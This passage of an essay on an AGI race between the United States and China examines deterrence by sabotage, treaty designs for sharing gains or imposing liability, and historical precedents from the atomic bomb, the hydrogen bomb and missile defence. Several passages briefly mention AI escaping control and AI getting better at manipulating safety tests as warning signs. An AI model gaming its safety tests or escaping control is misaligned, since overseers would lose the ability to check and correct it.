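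Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections, but Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat isn't credible until the state making it can see what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also concludes that reliable observation is harder than the scheme's designers admit.

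Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit.

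That is a reasonable answer about vagueness, but it doesn't deal with gradual progress. A power cut across half of America would be obvious to everyone. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) reports that Amodei pointed to accelerating AI-assisted AI research when he called for a slowdown in September 2026. Hendrycks wants states to watch this process, but it has no obvious moment at which a rival should strike.

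In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia (quoted in Mazarr, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would make states this nervous, and that MAIM at least adds warnings and smaller first steps. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the fear. But it also makes acting on that fear more acceptable, so it would reduce attacks only if its warnings prevented more of them than it encouraged.

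### Whether sabotage would stop it

Abecassis expects that developers would notice interference with a training run and restart from an earlier copy, because they watch the run closely and save copies as they go. Even the Stuxnet worm, a successful attack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. This outcome is closer to Root's model of mutual sabotage than to mutual restraint.

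Bombing might do more damage, but Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

The example used for the entry condition shows roughly how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a state. At feasibility odds of 50 percent, racing had an expected gain of $3.75 trillion and a net cost of $0.5 trillion. If sabotage either fails or ends the project completely, along with any danger from it, a state should stay out only if it expects sabotage to work at least 87 percent of the time. If being first were worth $500 trillion more than being second, instead of $50 trillion, sabotage would have to work more than 99 percent of the time. A larger prize gives rivals more reason to threaten sabotage but also makes the threat less likely to deter anyone.

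Abecassis acknowledges that governments often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the expected value favours racing. If it doesn't, the threat would have to include punishment beyond the loss of the project. In the example, if sabotage works half the time, the expected punishment must exceed about $1.4 trillion. This means attacking things other than AI projects, which is much more likely to lead to war.

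Rehman and his co-authors make a related point, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that gives up its programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that tries anyway. That state has to spend money on protection instead of research, and it may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignores every warning, its rivals learn how determined it is. This is a much weaker claim than the original one, because states would still be racing, though more slowly and with more sabotage.

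### Whether anyone would dare

States can threaten to retaliate against sabotage as well as threaten to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They might also doubt that American domination was imminent, especially if their own laboratories were close behind.

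Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of Wildeford and Delaney's other objections hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation. For instance, a state doesn't need to know who would sabotage its project to be deterred by the likelihood that somebody will. But Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of the American power grid supports Wildeford and Delaney here, because if a vague nuclear threat has protected the grid from cyberattack, a similar threat could protect data centres.

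MAIM also depends on what governments count as aggression. They currently regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage, so Wildeford and Delaney think attitudes would have to change a great deal for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and they see sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power.

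MAIM depends on projects remaining vulnerable, so its supporters want states not to protect them too heavily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Companies have good reasons to improve their security anyway, because criminals also want to steal their models.

A government that thinks AGI is unlikely has even less reason to risk a war over it. Suppose that coming second would cost a state $50 trillion, that its rival is sure to win if AGI is feasible, and that sabotage works half the time but carries a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war costing $100 trillion. The state should attack only if it thinks AGI has more than an 8 percent chance of being feasible. A 5 percent chance could justify entering the race in the earlier example, but it doesn't justify an attack here. Threats are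 therefore a poor way to stop a race that states have entered despite thinking AGI is unlikely.

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive military action. They judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. This is mildly reassuring about war but bad for MAIM, which depends on states expecting to be attacked if they try to gain a monopoly. It also suggests that the runner-up has reason to fear an attack by the winner, which might want to stop it from catching up.

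Some of MAIM's critics would do nearly the opposite. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and protect and disperse its data centres so that no first strike could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends a more resilient AI industry, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

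Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving as he expects, in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that nobody gets a chance to take over. If he is right, the first-mover advantage is smaller and states have less reason to race. But his plan is mainly meant to prevent war, and both countries would go on developing AI as fast as they liked.

### Sharing the prize

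A treaty could give the rival less to fear from losing by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. Tan takes the idea from the "windfall clause", a promise by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits.

Each dollar the winner gives the loser narrows the gap between them by two dollars, because the winner has one less and the loser has one more. If the loser gets 20 percent of the value, the winner keeps 80 percent, and the gap is 60 percent of the value instead of 100 percent.

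Tan calculates the share that would eliminate the suicide region, in which states deploy an AGI at an expected loss. With *p* as the control odds, *D* as the cost of a catastrophe to each state and *I* as the investment, it is:

**Follower's share = (1 − p)D / [I + 2(1 − p)D]**

The split must be closer to equal when the catastrophe is worse. With an investment of 1, control odds of 0.5 and a catastrophe cost of 10, the share is 5/11, or about 45 percent. If the catastrophe cost is 100, the share rises to 49.5 percent.

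Smaller shares do surprisingly little. With a catastrophe cost of 10, the thresholds are:

| Follower's share | Deploying beats coming second if AGI is worth more than | Deploying beats having no AGI if AGI is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 12 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 15 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 45% | 22 | 22 |

The suicide region lies between the two thresholds. A 20 percent share makes states wait for a more valuable AGI, but it also slightly widens the region. The winner has to give away some of the value, so an AGI must be worth more before the winner gains from deploying it.

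The required share is so large because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. A smaller payment may be enough in Abraham and colleagues' model, where both countries can hold back. In their example, being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. A country that breaks a mutual pause gains 6 after subtracting an expected harm of 10. If the winner pays the loser 20, the prizes become 80 and 40. Breaking the pause then gains a country only 8 in expected prize money, which is less than the expected harm, so the pause is stable.

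Two evenly matched countries would lose nothing on average from such a deal, since each is as likely to receive the payment as to make it. A country with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect to lose 12 from it. The leader therefore has the least reason to sign, unless it worries enough about catastrophe or about what the other side will do without a deal.

### Making the winner liable

Tan's other remedy is to fine a leader that deploys unsafely. Only the leader would pay the fine, so it would not cancel out as the catastrophe does. The leader would deposit money with an independent party before deploying, and would forfeit it by deploying an AGI without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to come before any catastrophe, because afterward there might be nobody left to collect it.

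He finds that a liability of twice *D*, equal to the harm to both countries, would eliminate the suicide region. With a catastrophe cost of 10, a liability of 20 raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 22, the same as a 45 percent share does.

In Tan's formula, the leader pays the penalty only if control fails, although he describes a deposit that the leader loses for any uncertified deployment. If the leader lost the deposit whether or not control failed, a deposit of 10 would be enough at a 0.5 chance of control. Neither sum is realistic, and Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks liability would work better for disasters that people survive, and that even a partial deposit would slow states down. But a state that expects to dominate the world may think that worth losing a deposit, and Kapelko objected that no authority above states could make one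 pay.

### Sharing discoveries

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggest a bargain in which the laggard promises to stay out of the most dangerous research and the leader shares other discoveries that it has already tested. The two sides would avoid duplicating work, the laggard would avoid repeating the leader's mistakes, and neither would have to hurry as much.

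Paying the laggard would be simpler than sharing discoveries, but each side would have reason to distrust the other. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once the laggard can no longer catch up. A sensible laggard will expect this and refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise.

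Whether threats or bargains can hold states back depends partly on how far apart the states are. If small advances in AI aren't worth much, the leader can persuade a laggard to give up competing, provided the laggard is far enough behind. If small advances are valuable and the stakes of being first are also high, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader into a deal, but not too close, presumably because a nearly level rival would rather try to win.

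Stafford and Trager find that some of these deals work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. A leader that hides a discovery usually gives up sales of products based on it. Those lost sales do less to discourage hiding the discoveries closest to AGI, which a state could use secretly for further research.

They compare the arrangement to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they agree not to build nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build these weapons and only nine have, though alliances are also part of the reason.

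The United States and China now fit the second case, in which advances are valuable and a deal is possible only when the gap between the two sides is moderate. Some Chinese models score above some of the leading American ones, so the gap may already be too small for a deal. Sharing technology would narrow it further, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a closer race is usually more dangerous. If the deal broke down, both countries would race with better technology and less room for safety precautions.

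### Current proposals and the problem of second place

Several writers proposed deals between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026, after the heads of leading American AI companies called for a slower pace. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that slows both countries.

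An equal slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position. In Roussel and colleagues' example, a trailing state could raise its chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent by breaking a mutual pause, which was worth doing if the harm from a catastrophe would be 2.5 times the value of the prize. Promising the loser just over 6 percent of the prize would remove the incentive to break the pause. So would a believable threat to throttle the trailing state if it raced, provided this cut its chance of winning to below 42 percent.

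The throttling must remain a threat, because a country that was throttled while keeping its side of the deal would end up in second place anyway. Controls on chips and computing power are an obvious tool. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between a transactional approach to these controls and firm enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely. If Washington trades the controls away for other concessions, it can't use them to get a slowdown.

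Wagman, who used to work on international efforts against money laundering, thinks the two countries should agree on when to slow down rather than how fast to go. They would choose warning signs in advance, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself or getting better at manipulating safety tests. If those signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified work would slow or stop. Neither country would have to trust the other, as long as cheating was easy enough to detect and the consequences were serious enough to deter it.

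This might suit China better than an equal slowdown, because the country in front would usually meet the warning signs first. For the same reason, American officials might see it as letting China catch up. If a warning in either country stopped work in both, the ranking would not change, and China would have the same objection as it had to an equal slowdown.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes the more modest proposal that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Neither government would have to do much, and the plan would have little effect on which of them wins.

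A moratorium on superintelligence would go furthest. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international halt to frontier AI, with signatories willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Abecassis prefers a line of this kind to MAIM's because foreign governments can see chip factories and large data centres much more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, and a line drawn that early leaves time to respond. Such a line also means giving up some useful AI. He suggests combining the threats with promises to share the benefits.

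| Proposal | What the United States gives | What China gives | What the United States fears | What China fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing under threat of throttling | A slower pace, and no throttling while China complies | A slower pace | Secret Chinese progress | Staying second for good |
| Agreed brakes | A pause when warning signs appear | The same | Losing its lead during a pause | American laboratories continuing in secret |
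| Sharing discoveries | Tested discoveries | Dangerous research | Helping a rival that later rejoins the race | The sharing stopping |
| Moratorium | Frontier development | The same | A hidden Chinese project | A hidden American project |

In every case, each country mainly gets the other's restraint. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought in September that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that Trump and Xi might cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks.

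### Who would enforce the sharing

A state that won the race to AGI and gained a decisive strategic advantage from it could keep the whole prize, because neither a court nor the loser's army could force it to share.

The deal is weaker from the start if states doubt that the winner will keep its promise. Suppose each state expects its rival, if it wins, to honour a promised 45 percent share only half the time, and would be no more reliable itself. The share is then worth about 23 percent, and the preemption threshold in Tan's model falls from 22 to less than 4. The treaty would nearly eliminate the first-mover advantage on paper, but both states would still have a strong reason to rush.

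It helps if the leader shares discoveries in advance, because the laggard keeps them whatever happens later. But the laggard can threaten to rejoin the race or commit sabotage only until the leader wins. Both threats would last longer if AGI arrived gradually, as Mazarr expects, because a laggard that could still defend itself after losing would still have something to bargain with.

A moratorium avoids the problem because nobody wins, but it has to last until somebody finds a safe way to build superintelligence. Then the two countries would again have to decide who builds it first and what the other gets.

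## What states did with earlier weapons projects of doubtful promise

Governments have had to decide before whether to pursue weapons that might not work, and many of their records of those decisions have been declassified. People who favour racing usually cite the atomic and hydrogen bombs. But Germany and Japan, which also knew that an atomic bomb was possible, made only small efforts to build one.

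### The atomic bomb in Britain and the United States

In 1940 the British government asked a group of physicists, code-named MAUD, whether anyone could build a uranium bomb. The MAUD Committee (1941) had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but now thought a bomb was practicable. It estimated that a plant producing enough uranium for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million and could supply the first bomb's uranium before 1944. The main uncertainty was that nobody could test the principle on a small scale. The committee knew that Germany had been collecting heavy water, a material used in nuclear research, and it thought any capable physicist would come up with the same ideas.

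In August 1941, Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, told him that the scientists working on an atomic bomb put the odds of success within two years at ten to one in favour. Cherwell's own estimate was between two to one against and even odds, but he still wanted to go ahead because he thought it would be "unforgivable" to let the Germans build one first. Churchill agreed, though Britain later moved most of its effort to North America.

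In May 1941 the American physicist Arthur Compton, in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, gave "better than even chances" of a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, only a step towards a bomb. He expected no bomb before 1945. His committee asked for six months of more intensive work, after which the results might show that the project wasn't worth pursuing. The research would cost about $2 million, and most of the physicists involved weren't suited to other important defence work. But Compton's main reason for going ahead was that an enemy might do it first.

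The British findings persuaded the Americans to move faster. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a government science adviser, said in September 1941, "We must do it first." Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took the proposal to President Roosevelt in October. He didn't wait for Compton's latest committee to finish checking it, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. In November that committee estimated that a bomb would need anywhere from 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium and that separating it would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

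Nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had got toward an atomic bomb. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush wrote to Roosevelt that the United States might be in a race, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out. Roosevelt replied two days later (memo to Bush, 1942), telling him to push ahead and calling time "very much of the essence". That December, in *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked for at least $315 million. The project eventually cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of American spending on the war.

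Fear of a rival started the American atomic bomb project, but the project didn't need that fear to continue. Late in 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. By April 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) gave different reasons for the project: the bomb should end the war sooner, and America would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how a project born of fear of Germany had acquired "a larger momentum".

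### Germany and Japan

Germany had a head start in nuclear research. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the army was organising uranium research within weeks of the outbreak of war. In the winter of 1941–42, army officials asked the scientists how soon they could build a nuclear weapon. The scientists said it would take years, so the army handed the research back to civilians.

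In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that an atomic bomb was possible in principle but would take at least two years even with full support. Speer recalled in his memoirs that he offered the scientists more money because they had asked for so little. When they later told him to expect nothing for three or four years, he gave up on the bomb and let them work on a reactor. Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much on its nuclear program as the United States did.

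According to Speer, Heisenberg also warned him that the Americans were probably ahead. The warning had little effect, because German officials expected the war to end before either side had a bomb. Speer had a reputation to repair when he wrote this, and historians still argue about how much Heisenberg wanted a bomb. But the army had reasoned the same way before Speer was involved.

Japan's navy consulted a committee of physicists in 1942 and 1943. They concluded that an atomic bomb was possible, but that even the United States would probably struggle to build one during the war. The army and navy each paid for a small laboratory programme anyway. The army's team, under Yoshio Nishina in Tokyo, failed to enrich uranium, and an air raid destroyed its equipment in April 1945.

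The Japanese physicists were badly wrong about the United States, and their forecast made a real danger look remote.

### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than American intelligence had expected. Within weeks several American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", although nobody had a workable design for one. It would use an atomic bomb to set off a far larger fusion explosion.

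The Atomic Energy Commission asked its panel of senior scientists, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, about building a hydrogen bomb. The panel's report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) gave a concerted effort "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years, but couldn't estimate the cost. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, arguing that it endangered humanity and that the country could already retaliate against a Soviet attack with its atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join the United States in pledging not to build it, and thought that if a country broke the pledge, its test would probably be detectable.

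The commissioners split three to two against going ahead. Lilienthal's memorandum to President Truman (1949), sent on behalf of the whole commission, said that the Super would take at least three years to build, that the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time, and that by 1956 it might add little to America's power to retaliate. Lee DuBridge, a scientific adviser, calculated that each Super would use resources that could make eight atomic bombs, and that 30 atomic bombs could do the same job as one Super against any realistic target. After allowing for other costs, he thought the Super was only two or three times cheaper for the area it destroyed.

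Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, thought the Super's opponents were inconsistent in calling it uniquely terrible while also saying that ordinary atomic bombs would do just as well. In a letter to Truman, he put the cost at $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the wartime project's, at a time when atomic weapons took under 1 percent of the national budget. He thought success was highly probable, perhaps by early 1952. If the Soviet Union got the Super first, he wrote, catastrophe was "all but certain", whereas if America got it first there was "a chance of saving ourselves". Tan makes almost the same comparison about AGI, except that McMahon was worried about surviving the Soviet Union and assumed that America would control its own bomb.

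The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb "intolerable" and said that American restraint wouldn't stop anyone else. Truman agreed. On 31 January 1950 he met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. According to a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

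In his letter to Lilienthal (1950), Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission only to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work for later. But Bundy writes that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, understood that a successful demonstration would lead promptly to production. In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

New calculations then suggested that the favoured design would not ignite, and Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (August 1950) reported that it was "still impossible to say" whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. Work continued, and early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a different design, which the United States tested in November 1952. The Soviet Union carried out its first thermonuclear test less than a year later.

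The physicist Herbert York later compared the two programmes and concluded that the United States could have done nothing until that first Soviet test and still have caught up in time, protected meanwhile by its much larger stock of atomic bombs. If he was right, the option to wait was valuable and Truman gained nothing by giving it up. Bundy finds York persuasive on the technology but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage from waiting. He thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but complains that nobody gave him a third, a ban on hydrogen bomb tests based on Fermi and Rabi's idea. The public might have been open to it. In a poll Galison and Bernstein cite, 73 percent supported developing the bomb and 18 percent didn't, but about half would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

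### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Success was much less likely in March 1983, when President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". He warned that the work might not be finished by the end of the century. To protect American cities, the defence would have had to stop nearly all of several thousand Soviet warheads. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least another decade of research to find out whether lasers and particle beams could provide such a defence.

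Reagan justified the Strategic Defense Initiative by pointing to the Soviet missile build-up, and his officials later added that the Soviet Union was researching missile defences of its own. The United States spent about $30 billion on the programme before the Clinton administration ended it in 1993. At its peak it cost about $4 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of the defence budget. The Pentagon lowered its aim from protecting cities to stopping part of a first Soviet salvo, but achieved neither. The Soviet Union mostly planned cheaper countermeasures, such as decoys and extra warheads, instead of racing to build its own defences.

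Even so, the project showed that a programme can obstruct an agreement long before anyone knows whether it will work. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would limit the research to the laboratory, but Reagan refused.

### Why some states raced and others didn't

| Decision | Chance of success, as officials heard it | Expected wait | Fear of a rival getting there first | What the state did |
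|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, United States, 1941–42 | Good | About four years | Strong | Full effort |
| Atomic bomb, Germany, 1942 | Possible in principle | Two to four years or more | Weak | Small research programme |
| Atomic bomb, Japan, 1943 | Possible in principle | Longer than the war | Weak | Two small laboratory programmes |
| Hydrogen bomb, United States, 1950 | Better than even | Three to five years | Strong | Full effort |
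| Missile shield, United States, 1983 | Poor | Decades | Moderate | Large research programme |

In the two famous races, officials heard odds of about even or better, well above the 5 percent in the earlier example of the entry condition. The missile shield is the only one of these cases in which a state spent heavily at poor odds, and that state could afford to. The hydrogen bomb shows that a state may also enter at decent odds and continue after they get worse.

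The United States and Germany had similar forecasts of how long a bomb would take but made opposite decisions, mainly because they expected the war to last different lengths of time. Compton expected no bomb for nearly four years, and German scientists told Speer it would take three or four. But Compton was planning for a struggle that might last "a decade or more", while German officials wanted weapons for a war they expected to finish sooner.

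Cost also helps explain the difference. The Manhattan Project took under 1 percent of American war spending, but the same factories would have burdened Germany far more, because it was short of labour and materials and within range of Allied bombers. None of the American programmes required the country to give up much else, so these cases are poor evidence that a state would spend, say, a tenth of its income on a project that would probably fail.

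Finally, the American programmes had determined advocates. McMahon, Teller and Lewis Strauss, one of the atomic energy commissioners, lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb, and Rabi later regretted that the scientists who opposed it had not lobbied too. Teller went on to promote the missile shield. Heisenberg, by contrast, didn't press Speer for a crash programme. Advocates also affect the odds of success that officials hear. McMahon accused the hydrogen bomb's opponents of playing down its chances to make it seem less urgent, and he expected success about three years sooner than they did.

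### How well the comparison fits AGI

In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. But people remember the Manhattan Project because it was enormous and it worked. Few people cite the nuclear-powered bomber as a precedent, though the United States spent about $1 billion on it over 15 years before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Governments presumably rejected many other weak ideas early on, so a list of famous projects exaggerates their willingness to pursue long shots.

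It is also clear when a bomb project has succeeded, because the bomb explodes. The American commissioners believed they could detect a first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. There may be no equally clear sign that a state has built AGI, which would make it harder for a government to know when it has won or when it should give up.

The bomb programmes earned no revenue while they were under way. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Henry Smyth recalls Conant telling colleagues in December 1941 that only the military value of atomic bombs justified an all-out effort. The commissioners saw no peacetime use for the hydrogen bomb. AI companies have paying customers, so AI development can continue at odds of success that would have ended a weapons project.

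Earlier weapons projects differ most from AGI in the odds of keeping control of the technology. Rendall and colleagues regard being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war as familiar dangers of arms races, but losing control of the technology as a new one. Physicists did have one such scare in 1942, when Teller's first rough equations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite light elements in the Earth's crust. According to Galison and Bernstein, better calculations had dispelled the worry by that summer, a decade before anyone tested such a bomb. AI researchers have no calculation that could settle whether an AGI would escape control.

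So we can learn little from these cases about whether a government would build something it thought might destroy its own country by accident. The closest case is the hydrogen bomb, which Truman went ahead with after his scientists told him in 1949 that it was a danger to all humanity. But they mostly feared what would happen if somebody used it, so Truman could build it and still hope that nobody ever would.

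## How much the first state to reach AGI would win

The United States won both of its nuclear races, but its atomic monopoly lasted only four years and its lead in testing hydrogen bombs less than one. People who expect the winner of an AGI race to dominate the world think its lead would grow instead of shrinking. They describe a route with four steps:

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | AI that does nearly all the research itself and has enough chips for its experiments |
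| A lead of months grows | Progress that gets faster as AI improves, and rivals who can't copy it |
| The lead becomes economic and military power | Factories, energy and armed forces that can put new ideas to use quickly |
| Rivals can't respond in time | A way around nuclear retaliation |

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI that does AI research could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions in which AI improves only its own software, chip technology as well, or the whole process including chip production. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company. An explosion that also relied on industry might start more gradually and would spread the gains across many countries. The argument that the first state to reach AGI would dominate therefore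 depends mostly on a software explosion.

Software gets harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas. Progress speeds up only if each improvement helps research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past rates of improvement that progress could speed up in this way. They think developers could find ways around two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the large amount of computing power that experiments often need. The need for computing power looks hard to avoid completely, since a million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips.

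Rendall and colleagues report that over half the respondents in the 2023 survey of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on current progress. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents' success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks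 they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

These rates are far from what an explosion needs. If AI did 46 percent of all research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.9 times as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 percent. The 46 percent also covers only the tasks researchers chose to delegate. The median OpenAI researcher would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the agents, so the agents are very valuable but can't replace the team. OpenAI says humans are still central to developing AI, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

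The best models have improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024 on the index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Models without the step-by-step reasoning introduced that month had improved by 6 points a year. A strong feedback loop would presumably make progress speed up. But success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so steady progress so far is weak evidence about what happens once AI can do almost all the work.

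### Whether a lead would grow

If two economies grow at the same constant percentage rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if AGI makes growth speed up. A country with AGI could turn its output into more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so a bigger economy would grow faster. In Forethought's simplest model:

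**Output after t years = starting output / (1 − k × starting output × t)**

The constant *k* sets how strongly growth responds to size. Suppose Country A starts at 60 and Country B at 40, *k* is 1/1,200, and they neither trade nor copy each other. A initially grows by about 5 percent a year and B by about 3.3 percent.

| Year | Country A | Country B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
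| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |

The formula gives A infinite output in year 20, so it can describe growth only until something runs short. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade makes dominance harder. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks AGI could raise the United States above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar change might raise America's to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

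A lead can also matter more without getting longer. If both countries' research speeds up tenfold, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. For a six-month lead to match the 20-to-30-year gap in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example, research would have to go 40 to 60 times as fast.

All this assumes that the follower has to make its own discoveries, but it could copy the leader's instead. Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to its argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even a graph of the results in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model they can buy access to, and they can take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works.

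They can also steal. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection published by RAND, Miles Brundage notes that hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023. In 2024 US authorities arrested a Chinese national over the theft of AI secrets from Google.

Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. If the United States led, its government would have to block sales that American companies were competing to make. Much of the value of AGI would come from using it with workers and factories abroad. If American AI taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, those robots would add to Germany's industrial capacity.

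A comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes a much stronger claim: once AIs do all the research, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The reason given is that there would be no human researchers to leak secrets and human spies couldn't join the team. This is a good reason to expect fewer leaks from laboratories, but secrets could still leak through products, which a country has to sell abroad to earn foreign income from them.

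### How far behind China is

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Its successor had passed several leading American models by October.

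Other measures give the gap as a percentage:

- Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).
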